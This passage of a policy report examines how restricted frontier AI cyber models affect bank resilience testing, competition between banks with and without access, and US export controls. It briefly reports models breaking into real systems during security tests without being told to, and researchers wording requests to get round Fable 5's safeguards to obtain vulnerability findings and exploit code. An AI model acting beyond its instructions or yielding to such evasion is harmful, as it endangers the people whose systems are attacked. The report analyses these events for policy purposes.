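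The espionage scenario is the hardest to prepare for. Tested backups and rehearsed recovery help a bank restart after a disruption, but a spy tries not to cause one. A bank that recovered perfectly in every exercise could still lose its customers' secrets, so it would need to invest more in monitoring its networks and dividing them into separate segments.

In all six scenarios, the attackers are people who mean harm. But during the summer's security tests, models got into real systems even though nobody had told them to attack outsiders. In September the Bank of England said that the growing number of such incidents had increased firms' need to prepare, according to Al Bayan's *«المركزي البريطاني»: قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على التصرف باستقلالية تزيد من المخاطر المالية* (2026). A seventh scenario, in which a developer's own test goes wrong and reaches a bank, would now be plausible.

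### How a cyber stress test works

In an ordinary stress test, the authority describes a deep recession and the bank calculates how much capital it would have left. In a cyber stress test, the authority examines how long the bank would take to restore its services, because capital cannot restart a payment system. The authority might describe an attack that has corrupted the bank's account records. The bank then explains, hour by hour, who would notice, which systems it would shut down, which payments it would send first and when customers could use the service again.

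The authority compares each bank's answers with that bank's impact tolerances and with the other banks' answers. It may find that two banks each plan to send their urgent payments through the other. These plans would fail if the same attack hit both banks.

The ECB's 2024 stress test required 109 banks to assume that every preventive measure had failed and that an attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. This approach suits a supervisor without access to a restricted AI model, because the damage matters more in such a test than the tool that caused it.

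The people who write an attack scenario have to decide how many banks the attack hits, how quickly it spreads and whether outside suppliers can help. All of these depend partly on the attackers' tools. If they base the scenario on last year's attackers, they may allow banks two days for something that would now happen in an afternoon. The Bank of England said in July that future tests would probably need to give more weight to simultaneous trouble at many firms and to failures that spread through suppliers.

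In October the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group ran one such test, an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud computing provider. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported the same month that the Bank was considering a test of AI's effect on finance. In November the Bank confirmed its plans for testing cyber risk. It will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how firms and the whole sector respond and restore services. The Bank also scheduled a separate exercise in December for the authorities to practise coordinating their responses to several AI-related incidents at once.

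The exercise for the authorities may be the more urgent of the two. A bank can practise closing its own website at any time, but it cannot practise a central bank's decision, such as whether to keep the settlement system open late because three banks are in trouble.

Business Quarter also reports a survey in which 88% of responding financial firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. This figure measures how widely firms share the concern, not how likely a serious attack is, and "moderate or high" is a broad category.

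### Attack exercises without the attacker's model

In a controlled attack exercise, a bank pays specialists to break into its real systems. The Bank of England's version is called CBEST. One company studies who might attack this particular bank and how. A second team uses that research to plan an attack and carries it out over several weeks. Only a few people at the bank know about it, so the security staff respond as they would to a real intruder. Afterwards, the attackers and the security staff review what happened together, and the bank agrees with its supervisor what to repair.

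The exercise may represent the attacker less realistically than it represents the bank. The research covers what known groups have done before, so it does not show what they will do with a model they do not yet have. The hired team may also be too slow to imitate an attacker using AI. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a program functions without its source code. A human expert needed about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long.

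Suppose a bank usually finds and removes intruders within eight hours. It would pass a test by a hired team that needs 20 hours to take over the network, but an attacker who needs only five hours would succeed. The 20-hour figure is close to the institute's own for a person on its easier practice network, and the five-hour figure is close to its own for GPT-6.2 Astra on the harder one.

A simulated attack carried out without the best AI model can show that a bank is weak, because if it succeeds, a real attacker with that model could probably get in too. But a failed attack shows only that the bank can stop similarly equipped attackers.

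The organisers can partly make up for this by giving the team a stolen password, a starting point inside the network or the details of an unpatched flaw. This imitates the result of having a better model without needing one. They can also shorten the time the bank has to respond. But they have to guess how large an advantage to give, and a guess that is too generous could lead the bank to spend money in the wrong places.

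No hired team can safely imitate an attack on 20 banks at once, or do lasting damage to see whether a bank recovers. Stress tests on paper cover those cases better. The Bank of England is now updating its CBEST penetration tests to reflect what attackers can do, according to Business Quarter.

### Rebuilding from nothing and providing a minimum service

Even a strong bank may fail to keep intruders out, so the Bank of England is asking whether recovery standards are high enough. In July it said it might set higher expectations for certain systems critical to UK financial stability.

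In a "bare metal rebuild", staff start with blank computers and install the operating system, then the bank's programs and finally its data, in an environment cut off from the ordinary network. A bank usually restores backups onto machines it still trusts. After a deep intrusion, however, it may not know which machines to trust, and an intruder hidden in the administrators' own tools could undo the repair within minutes.

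A rebuild is slow and needs clean copies of everything, including old programs that nobody has installed from scratch for years. The bank also has to know when the intruder got in. If last night's backup already contains the intruder's changes, the bank must use an older one and reconstruct the missing transactions. If the intruder used a flaw that has no patch, the rebuilt system will have the same flaw, and the bank must find another way to protect the system before reconnecting it.

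The other example is a "stand-in facility", a separate system that delivers a minimum level of service while the main one is down. Similarly, card networks can already approve some purchases on behalf of a bank that does not respond, within limits the bank has set in advance. A stand-in for a whole bank might let customers withdraw a little cash and make only urgent payments, such as wages. Some people would spend money they did not have, so the limits would need to be low.

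A rebuild and a stand-in facility would work well together, because a rebuild might take days and most people cannot wait that long to be paid. But a stand-in facility that ran the same software as the main system could be compromised by the same exploit. A facility shared by many small banks would be cheaper for each of them, but it would add another component whose failure could affect them all.

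Business Quarter's account of the November report mentions no new standard for either option. The 2027 stress test should at least give the Bank better evidence about whether existing arrangements are fast enough.

### A choice between waiting and preparing

Scenarios can show a supervisor what could happen, but not how much to spend. Suppose a supervisor can wait, ask for moderate preparation or ask for full preparation, and that the attackers' model will turn out to be either weak or strong. The costs below are invented and include both the preparation and any damage from attacks. Regret is the cost of the supervisor's choice minus what the best choice would have cost.

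| Choice | Cost if weak | Cost if strong | Regret if weak | Regret if strong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Moderate preparation | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Full preparation | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If the model proves strong, full preparation is the best choice and costs 30. Waiting costs 100, so a supervisor who waited would regret the difference of 70. Moderate preparation is never the best choice in hindsight, but it never costs more than 10 above the best choice. A supervisor who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should therefore choose moderate preparation, and can do so without estimating probabilities.

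With a probability, the supervisor can compare average costs instead. If p is the chance that the model proves strong, the expected costs are:

- waiting: 100p
- moderate preparation: 10 + 30p
- full preparation: 30

Moderate preparation is cheaper than waiting when p is above 1/7 (about 14%) and cheaper than full preparation when p is below 2/3 (about 67%). Two officials who estimate p at 20% and 60% can therefore agree on moderate preparation.

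### What a test would be worth

Ingham reports that Bailey, in an article on 30 September, called "rigorous model testing" a sensible starting point for governing frontier AI and said it should happen before and after a model's release. We can use the same invented costs to work out how much a supervisor should pay for such a test.

At even odds, the best choice without a test is moderate preparation, with an expected cost of 25. A perfect test would let the supervisor wait if the model was weak, at a cost of 0, and prepare fully if it was strong, at a cost of 30. The expected cost would fall to

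0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15,

so the test is worth 10. In fact it is worth exactly 10 at any probability between 14% and 67%, and less outside that range. If the chance of a strong model is only 5%, the supervisor would wait anyway, and the test is worth 3.5.

Real tests are sometimes wrong, and errors quickly reduce their value. Suppose a test is right 80% of the time. If it indicates a strong model, the chance that the model is strong rises to 80%, and the supervisor prepares fully, at a cost of 30. If it indicates a weak one, that chance falls to 20%. This is still above 14%, so the supervisor asks for moderate preparation, at an expected cost of 16. The average expected cost is 23, and the test is worth only 2. A test that was right 65% of the time would be worth nothing, because the supervisor would choose moderate preparation whatever the result.

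If banks did nothing until the results arrived and lost more than 10 by waiting, even a perfect test would leave them worse off than moderate preparation without a test. In this example, access to a restricted model therefore helps a supervisor only if the results are reliable and timely enough to change what it tells banks to do. Access may have other uses, such as finding flaws to repair, which the example leaves out.

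### Where the calculation can mislead

The answer depends heavily on the costs, which supervisors may know no better than the probabilities. Moderate preparation looks good partly because it limits the cost to 40 if the model is strong. If it worked less well and that cost rose to 70, its largest regret would be 40, and full preparation would be better by that measure. If waiting could cost 1,000 instead of 100, waiting would be sensible only if the chance of a strong model was below about 1%.

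When a supervisor minimises regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the decision. Suppose a bank can combine full preparation with insurance that costs 15 and pays 40 if the model proves strong. The combination costs 45 if the model is weak and 5 if it is strong. The best possible result with a strong model is now 5, so the regret from moderate preparation rises to 35. Full preparation without insurance then has the smallest maximum regret, at 30, so the supervisor switches to it from moderate preparation even though neither option has changed. This is a good reason to use regret as a check on a decision and not as the only rule.

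"Weak" and "strong" are also too simple. The espionage scenario fits neither column well, because the damage comes slowly and much of it may never be discovered. The answer can also change, since a model that is weak in June may have a strong successor by December. A supervisor can decide in stages, asking for moderate preparation now and more later, provided that banks start early on work that takes years, such as replacing old systems.

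Finally, the example counts all the damage, including harm to other banks and the public, but the bank may bear only part of it. Suppose the bank bears a fifth of the damage and pays for all its own preparation. If the model is strong, waiting then costs the bank 20 and moderate preparation costs it 16. At even odds, its expected cost is 10 if it waits and 13 if it prepares moderately, so it will wait. When everyone's losses are counted, the expected cost is 50 for waiting and 25 for moderate preparation.

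## Competition when only some firms have the model

How well a bank can prepare also depends on the tools it can get. In spring 2026 a few large banks were searching their software with Mythos Preview, while most of their competitors could not buy the same access at any price. Supervisors were used to some banks having better technology than others, but they had less experience with an outside company deciding which banks could have it.

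### Technological leads and distorted competition

In *Competitiveness of the German banking sector*, Michael Theurer says that banks on a level playing field compete through "their efficiency, innovation and sound risk management". A competitive distortion is an advantage a firm gains from another source, such as a subsidy its rivals do not receive or a supplier that refuses to serve them.

Most technological leads do not distort competition. If one bank has a better fraud detector because it hired good engineers, its rivals can hire engineers or buy a similar product, and their customers will eventually benefit too.

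Access to a tool can distort competition if competitors could not get it by paying the same price and taking the same precautions. Most banks could not get Mythos Preview on those terms in April. Anthropic had a good reason to refuse them, because it did not yet have safeguards against misuse, but a justified refusal can still have that effect.

Anthropic's way of choosing partners also favoured large firms. When it expanded the programme in June, it wrote that the partners were alike in that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. A bank with 80 million customers meets that condition more easily than one with 80,000. Favouring large banks makes sense for public safety, since the same repair protects more people. But a bank that gets the tool because of its size could then grow even larger as a result.

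Excluded firms can try to build a substitute. The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic's Mythos* reports that BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank, was one of several European institutions helping the French AI company Mistral develop a cyber model. A good substitute would end the competitive distortion, but BNP Paribas has to wait while its American competitors make repairs.

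### The banks with early access

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists only one bank, JPMorganChase, among the launch partners. Within two weeks, reporters had linked four more American banks to the model. Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026), in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, reported that the chief executives of two of these banks had told analysts they had access. The evidence for the other two was an anonymous source.

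| Bank | Position in April and May 2026 | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | Access from the launch | Anthropic |
| Morgan Stanley | Access by mid-April | Its chief executive, Ted Pick |
| Goldman Sachs | Access by mid-April | Its chief executive, David Solomon |
| Bank of America | Reportedly access from the launch | An anonymous source |
| Citigroup | Reportedly using the model for internal tests | An anonymous source |
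| British banks | Access planned for late April | Anthropic's head for the UK |
| MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho | Access expected in late May | An anonymous source |

Access outside the United States is harder to establish. On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Later that month Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) cited anonymous sources who expected European banks to have it within days or weeks. But on 13 May Elderson said that euro-area banks' lack of access made it "even more critical that banks step up and act now", Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

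Japan's three largest banks took their request for access to Anthropic's Mythos model to the US government, meeting Bessent on 12 May. The American side signalled that it would consider access favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The next day, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) attributed that timing to one person with direct knowledge of the plan.

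Anthropic gave roughly 150 more organisations access to the model in June but declined to name them, according to CP24's *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). It did not list banking among the industries the expansion was meant to help. Banks could therefore no longer be sure whether their competitors had access.

The public release of Claude Fable 5 did not put all banks on equal terms. When Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, after the export-control order, it added further safeguards, according to *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026). Any bank could now buy Fable 5, but often could not use it for the kind of work that JPMorganChase had been doing since April.

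The distortion has probably shrunk since October, when Anthropic began accepting applications for Mythos access. A bank that has not applied can no longer blame only the developer for its lack of access. A bank rejected for poor security has a weaker complaint than the banks that could not apply in April, though it may need the model more than they did.

### Joachim Nagel's case for wider access

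Joachim Nagel, the president of the Bundesbank, called for wider access at a conference in Rome on 21 April. Nagel (2026), in *Already here, not yet everywhere*, was speaking mainly about AI's effects on growth, inflation and financial stability. His remarks on Mythos, as Koranyi (2026), in *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*, reports them, amount to an argument in five steps:

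1. Mythos appears able to find and exploit flaws in financial institutions' software quickly.
2. The same ability can improve a bank's security or help someone attack it.
3. The authorities must prevent misuse.
4. A bank without the model is at a disadvantage against a bank that has it.
5. All relevant institutions should therefore have access.

Nagel wanted wide access "to avoid competitive distortions". That reason depends on the fourth step, although he did not state that step explicitly.

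The claims about Mythos's abilities have held up well. Nagel could only describe what the model "appears" capable of, but within three weeks large American banks were repairing flaws it had found in their systems.

Giving more organisations access to the model makes misuse more likely. Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance per year (an invented figure) of letting an intruder or a dishonest employee misuse it. The chance of at least one such case in a year is then about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 99% with 5,000. Anthropic can cut off a user it catches, because users reach the model over the internet and do not hold a copy. Even so, a developer that gave every bank access would have to plan for some misuse.

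Some bankers without confirmed access accepted this trade-off. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, told journalists that everyone was trying to get the model but that he thought it right to limit access for now. But according to Sims and colleagues, some banks without access questioned whether JPMorganChase had received an advantage, and a source expected the subject to come up in discussions with the US Treasury.

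The claim that banks without the model are at a disadvantage had the least evidence. Nagel himself gave a reason for caution in the same speech. He said that when factories first bought electric motors, their productivity rose little because they did not reorganise production straight away. A bank that has Mythos but too few people to check and repair the flaws the model finds may also gain little. Morgan Stanley's Pick also expected "other competitive products", and a lead of a few months may be too short for customers to notice.

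Nagel's conclusion also depends on which institutions are "relevant". The Star's *Mythos access must be granted on level playing field, Nagel says* (2026) interprets him as saying that the model should not be available only to a few big American corporations. Widening access could mean adding 20 large European banks or several thousand small ones. For a small bank that runs a supplier's software, the relevant institution may be the supplier.

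This is a strong argument for letting banks of similar importance apply on equal terms, but a much weaker one for giving every bank the model, because a bank that can't use it well gains little and adds to the risk of misuse.

### Safer systems, and where attackers may go instead

The most direct advantage of access is that a bank can repair flaws before anyone exploits them. In May, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that the large banks were making urgent fixes and upgrading software. According to Quartz (2026), Mythos was finding between several hundred and several thousand weaknesses, most of low to moderate severity.

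The drop in break-ins at these banks is still only a prediction. Large banks were rarely breached before Mythos, so showing that the rate had fallen could take years.

In the first months, access to the model also created work and risks for banks. Reuters' sources thought the repairs might disrupt services for customers. US regulators delayed some cyber examinations to give banks more time, and alarm inside the big banks had partly given way to "a long to-do list", according to Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026). A competitor without the model had the same kinds of flaws but no list of them to work through, so it may have looked better run in May.

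If large banks become safer, small ones could become less safe even if their own defences stay the same. In June Elderson said that banks' past investment had made them harder to attack, prompting many attackers to turn to less well-prepared industries. Criminals who give up on a large bank may likewise try a small one. This is a prediction, but a plausible one, since thieves care more about how much effort an attack takes than about which bank they attack.

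### Fixed costs and small banks

The charge for using the model is not the main obstacle for a small bank, because the bill rises with the amount of software to be searched. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. A run of 100 million tokens, the UK institute's limit for one attempt on its practice network, would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. If a typical search of one program costs $3,500, a large bank with 2,000 programs would pay $7 million to search each of them once, and a small bank with 50 programs would pay $175,000.

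Other costs hardly depend on a firm's size. Someone has to set up a safe environment for the model, check its findings, and write and test the repairs. If a capable team costs €5 million a year, it adds 0.1% to the expenses of a bank that spends €5 billion a year and 10% to those of a bank that spends €50 million. The small bank could manage with a smaller team, but 0.1% of its expenses is only €50,000, which would not pay for one specialist.

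Elderson acknowledged in June that smaller banks may struggle to pay for this work, but noted that bank profits were strong at the time. He also treated reliable service as part of competitiveness, because a bank that loses its customers' trust will struggle to compete. On that view, a small bank that saves money on security is giving up future business.

He was willing to simplify other rules for small banks. He mentioned possibly raising the €5 billion size limit for the EU's lighter regime, provided that banks still managed their risks prudently. A bank that spends less on reports could spend more on patches, but it might not.

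The European Systemic Risk Board's June warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), also cites fixed costs, along with a shortage of specialists, as a reason some institutions will cope worse than others. In the United States, a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026) on 1 May likewise acknowledged that smaller banks may lack their larger peers' resources but still need to offer customers the latest technology.

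Small banks seem to feel the pressure. In a survey reported by National Mortgage News, 66% of respondents at community banks, which are small local American lenders, put better security and fraud prevention among their top five spending priorities for 2026, compared with 44% at national banks. The figures reflect priorities rather than amounts spent, and they include ordinary fraud. The burden of fixed costs on small banks is well established, but there isn't yet good evidence that they have lost business because of Mythos.

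### Deposits, credit ratings and borrowing costs

In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, customers might move their money to banks they think are better protected. The nearest evidence comes from an ordinary banking crisis. When several American banks failed in 2023, depositors "didn't pause to study balance sheets or charters" but moved money wherever they thought it would be safest, according to *Deposit insurance reform is about paychecks and communities*, a reader's letter in American Banker.

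The comparison is imperfect. In 2023 depositors feared losing their uninsured deposits if their bank failed. After a cyberattack, a bank may have plenty of money but be unable to pay it out. Deposit insurance does not help an employer pay wages on Friday, so companies with large accounts would probably be the first to leave.

Depositors would be more likely to react to an outage than to a list of Anthropic's partners. Urgent repairs can cause outages, so a bank with early access could even lose some customers at first. It is still only a prediction that deposits will move towards banks with the model.

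The same is true of credit ratings, which are agencies' opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. The ESRB's story about small banks includes downgrades and higher borrowing costs, but its formal warning mentions neither. A rating agency would also have little reason to ask which AI model a bank uses if it could see how quickly the bank patches and recovers.

The effect could still be serious if it happened. A bank that borrows €500 million from investors at a rate 0.2 percentage points higher pays an extra €1 million a year in interest. For a small bank, that could be most of the security budget, so investors' doubts about its defences could weaken them.

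### Early knowledge of shared flaws

A bank with the model may find a flaw in database software that hundreds of other banks also use. It can restrict access to its own database the same day. The other banks usually learn of the flaw when the software's maker releases a patch, which may take weeks.

Early users have had this head start, and they have shared some of what they learned. Reuters reported that the large American banks were helping inform smaller banks without access so that the smaller banks could prepare their systems. Canepa reports in *ECB tells banks to invest more to get a grip on AI* that an American bank with access gave a presentation to euro-area lenders in late May, at a meeting with the ECB.

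A large bank that has the model cannot safely tell its competitors everything it learns, because a description of an unpatched flaw sent to 500 of them would probably leak. It can advise them to restrict access to a certain kind of system or to keep staff free for a large update. That advice is useful, but the competitors still depend on what the bank chooses to say.

A bank could also use early knowledge of a serious flaw in a company's software to bet against that company's shares, which would probably count as insider dealing. This concern is theoretical so far, but a bank with both a trading business and access to the model should keep the two apart.

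### Seventy shared flaws and thirty private ones

JPMorganChase and its competitors run much of the same software, so a defender of restricted access can argue that early users help everyone. When an early user finds a flaw in an operating system and the maker fixes it, every bank can install the patch. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the whole industry, and many of the partners it added in June were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on.

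An invented example shows how far this argument holds. A large bank has the model and a small bank does not. Each bank has 100 flaws in its systems, 70 in software that both banks use and 30 in its own code. The large bank finds all 100 on 1 January. Within 5 days it restricts access to the systems affected by the shared flaws to protect itself, and within 30 days it repairs its own code.

The makers of the shared software take 60 days to produce patches, and the small bank needs another 30 days to install them. Nobody looks for the flaws in the small bank's own code, so they stay open all year. The year's exposure is the number of flaws multiplied by the days each stays open.

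| | Large bank | Small bank | Either bank if nobody had the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 shared flaws | 350 | 6,300 | 25,550 |
| 30 flaws in own code | 900 | 10,950 | 10,950 |
| Total days of exposure | 1,250 | 17,250 | 36,500 |

The small bank's exposure falls by more than half, although it has paid for none of the searching, so the defender of restricted access is right that the small bank benefits too. But the two banks started with equal exposure, and the small bank now has almost 14 times as much as the large one. Nagel's worry about competition can therefore hold even if every bank becomes safer.

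Although 70% of the flaws were in shared software, the flaws in the small bank's own code account for nearly two-thirds of its remaining exposure. Patches for shared software cannot fix those, so the small bank has to search its own code. A weaker public model might find many of the same flaws.

The example overstates the benefit of early discovery because it treats every day of exposure as equally dangerous, when attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch. For each of the 70 shared flaws, the small bank takes 30 days to install a patch that is already public, which adds up to 2,100 days of exposure. If a day of exposure after a patch's release is more than about ten times as dangerous as a day before it, the small bank would have been safer that year if nobody had found the shared flaws. If the bank installed patches in 10 days, that threshold would be about 30 times. A bank that is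 slow to install patches can therefore be less safe when others find flaws, at least until attackers would have found those flaws themselves.

Small banks may also share less software with JPMorganChase than the example assumes. Many American community banks rent their main accounting system from a specialist supplier that the largest banks do not use. If only 40 of the small bank's 100 flaws were in software that the large bank also ran, 60 would remain after all the patches.

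In ProSight's *A Call to Action with Mythos in View*, some community bankers said they would rely on industry groups and on big banks as "canaries in the coal mine". Big banks' warnings help community banks only where both use the same systems, so a supplier's own efforts may matter more. The *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* from ICBA, a trade association for community banks, advises them to ask their suppliers how they are responding to the new cyber capabilities. A supplier that has the model and uses it well can protect hundreds of banks with one search for flaws.

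Banks without access also miss the chance to practice using the model. An early user learns how to guide it, discard false alarms and move repairs through the bank quickly, and most of this will still be useful with the next restricted model. A competitor that gets access six months later starts with less experience of the same tool.

### Protection that benefits other banks

A patch for shared software is close to what economists call a public good. Banks that did not pay for it can still use it, and one bank's use does not leave less for the others. Public goods tend to be scarce because each person hopes that somebody else will pay.

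Suppose that searching a shared component costs €3 million and would save each of 20 banks €1 million in expected losses. The search is worth €20 million to the group, but no bank will pay €3 million to save €1 million. If all 20 contributed €150,000, each would gain €850,000. But a bank that let the other 19 pay for the search would gain the full €1 million.

Suppose one bank is large enough that the search would save it €4 million. It will pay for the whole search, and the other 19 will gain €19 million without paying. This is an argument for giving large banks early access, because they have the most reason to do work that also helps others. But a large bank will stop when another search would cost it more than it saves. If a second search cost another €3 million and saved the large bank €2 million and everyone else €10 million, nobody would do it.

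Nagaraj and Lee, the two Federal Reserve economists, reach a similar result in their model of attacks that can spread. When each participant decides for itself how much to spend on prevention, all of them spend too little, and the shortfall grows with the damage that a participant's failure would do to others. For example, a bank that would lose €10 million in a break-in ignores a sixth of the total harm if everyone else would lose €2 million, and nine-tenths if everyone else would lose €90 million. They see this as a reason to regulate cyber risk across the whole system. Their result is theoretical, and they have not measured the shortfall at real banks.

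Competition can add to the problem by giving a bank that has the model a reason to keep its search methods secret. Those methods may be a more valuable part of its lead than the flaws it finds. The bank has little to gain from hiding a flaw in shared software, because it has to tell the maker to get a proper repair. The American bank that briefed its European competitors shows that some early users will share more than they have to, but one presentation is weak evidence of how much they hold back.

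Large banks also have a self-interested reason to help small ones. The ESRB warns that the weakest link may affect the whole system, and a large bank exchanges payments with many small ones. After a large bank has searched its own systems nine times, a tenth search may find very little, and the money might protect it better if spent on the first search of a small bank's software.

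## Access controlled by foreign companies and governments

A bank outside the United States can lose access to a restricted model without having done anything wrong. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Other governments and the banks they supervise had no say in the decision.

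Strategic dependence means relying on a defensive tool that another state or its companies can withdraw. Almost every bank relies on foreign suppliers, and most of the time this is an ordinary business risk. If a software company goes bankrupt or doubles its prices, the bank usually has some warning and can enforce its contract, bargain or move to a competitor.

A government order cutting off access leaves the bank with fewer options. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that such an order can take effect in days, the supplier cannot restore access, and customers usually have no claim under their contracts. The government can restore access selectively, for example to countries that agree to limit their dealings with China. Attackers may still have comparable tools, since they ignore export licences.

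Buying a model through several intermediaries does not protect access to it. In June, companies that used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. Using models from a second developer gives better protection, but less if both developers answer to the same government.

How much a bank is harmed by losing access to a model depends on how it uses the model. A bank that has used it to find and repair software flaws keeps those repairs, but a bank whose security team uses it to review alarms every night loses some protection immediately. Woodward and Rogoyski think the danger is mainly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins.

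### The order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

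The letter cited national security but did not explain the specific concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had worded their requests so that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit code. If these results are correct, the order took Fable 5 away from defenders but did not stop attackers from doing anything the researchers had demonstrated.

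Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Officials might reasonably have feared that if a trick worked on minor flaws, it would soon work on serious ones, and a short pause would have given them time to find out. But this argument applies only to Fable 5. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of vetted partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was a weak reason to take Mythos 5 from them.

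On 26 June the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, starting with American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The commitments included giving the government early access to major new models and telling it quickly about serious ways around their safeguards.

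Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 18 days of controls. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters are private, and the government does not have to publish a rule first, so even a foreign supervisor that follows new American legislation closely could miss one.

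*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

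Both grounds were questionable. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence services is also a weak basis for requiring a licence for a bank in Paris.

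An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. Now that the controls are gone, a court may have little reason to decide the case. This administration or a later one could then send a similar letter to another developer without knowing whether the first was lawful.

Woodward and Rogoyski answer the objection that June was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. Some evidence supports this. Mayer Brown reports that on the day the department relaxed the controls, another developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' names. The US government also still helps review applications for the highest tier of Mythos access.

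### Access by country

Before June, Anthropic's choice of partners was the main obstacle to foreign access. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) reported on 24 April that senior European bankers and regulators knew of no European financial institution with access to the model. The Next Web reported that no European government had access when euro-area finance ministers discussed the model on 4 May. This must mean EU governments, since the UK's AI Security Institute had already published its tests of the model.

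The expansion of 2 June nominally changed this. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries friendly to the United States. The list includes seven EU member states (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) and omits the other 20. It comes from one anonymous source and does not identify which organisations were banks. The export order came ten days later, so many of the new partners can have had little time to use their access.

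After the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. On 10 September an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months before ENISA did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

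| Place | Before the June order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | JPMorganChase and reportedly four other large banks | Approved organisations regained Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute had access, and Anthropic had promised it to banks | The institute tested Mythos 5 in July, but banks' access is unconfirmed |
| Euro area | No banks in mid-May; some organisations in at least six countries reportedly included in June | ENISA has had Mythos 5 since September, but banks' access is unconfirmed |
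| Japan | The three largest banks expected access in late May | Unconfirmed |

Banks in any country have been able to apply for some access since October, so access in December is better than the unconfirmed entries suggest. ENISA does not supervise banks, but its tests could help the ECB a great deal if it shares them in enough detail.

The European Systemic Risk Board's July note describes Project Glasswing as "effectively halted", but this was out of date when the note appeared, because the controls had ended on 30 June. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the board adopted its related warning on 25 June, when the order was still in force, and published it on 7 July, which probably explains the outdated description.

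The note was still right about the broader position. Foreign partners were waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended, and the EU had just seen how quickly access could end.

### The ESRB's argument about dependence outside the EU

Most companies able to build such models are in the United States, and some are in China. The ESRB names France's Mistral as the only prominent one headquartered in the EU. It concludes that early access to future models "cannot be assumed" and that a foreign government could use access to pressure Europe, as governments already do with advanced chips and rare earth minerals.

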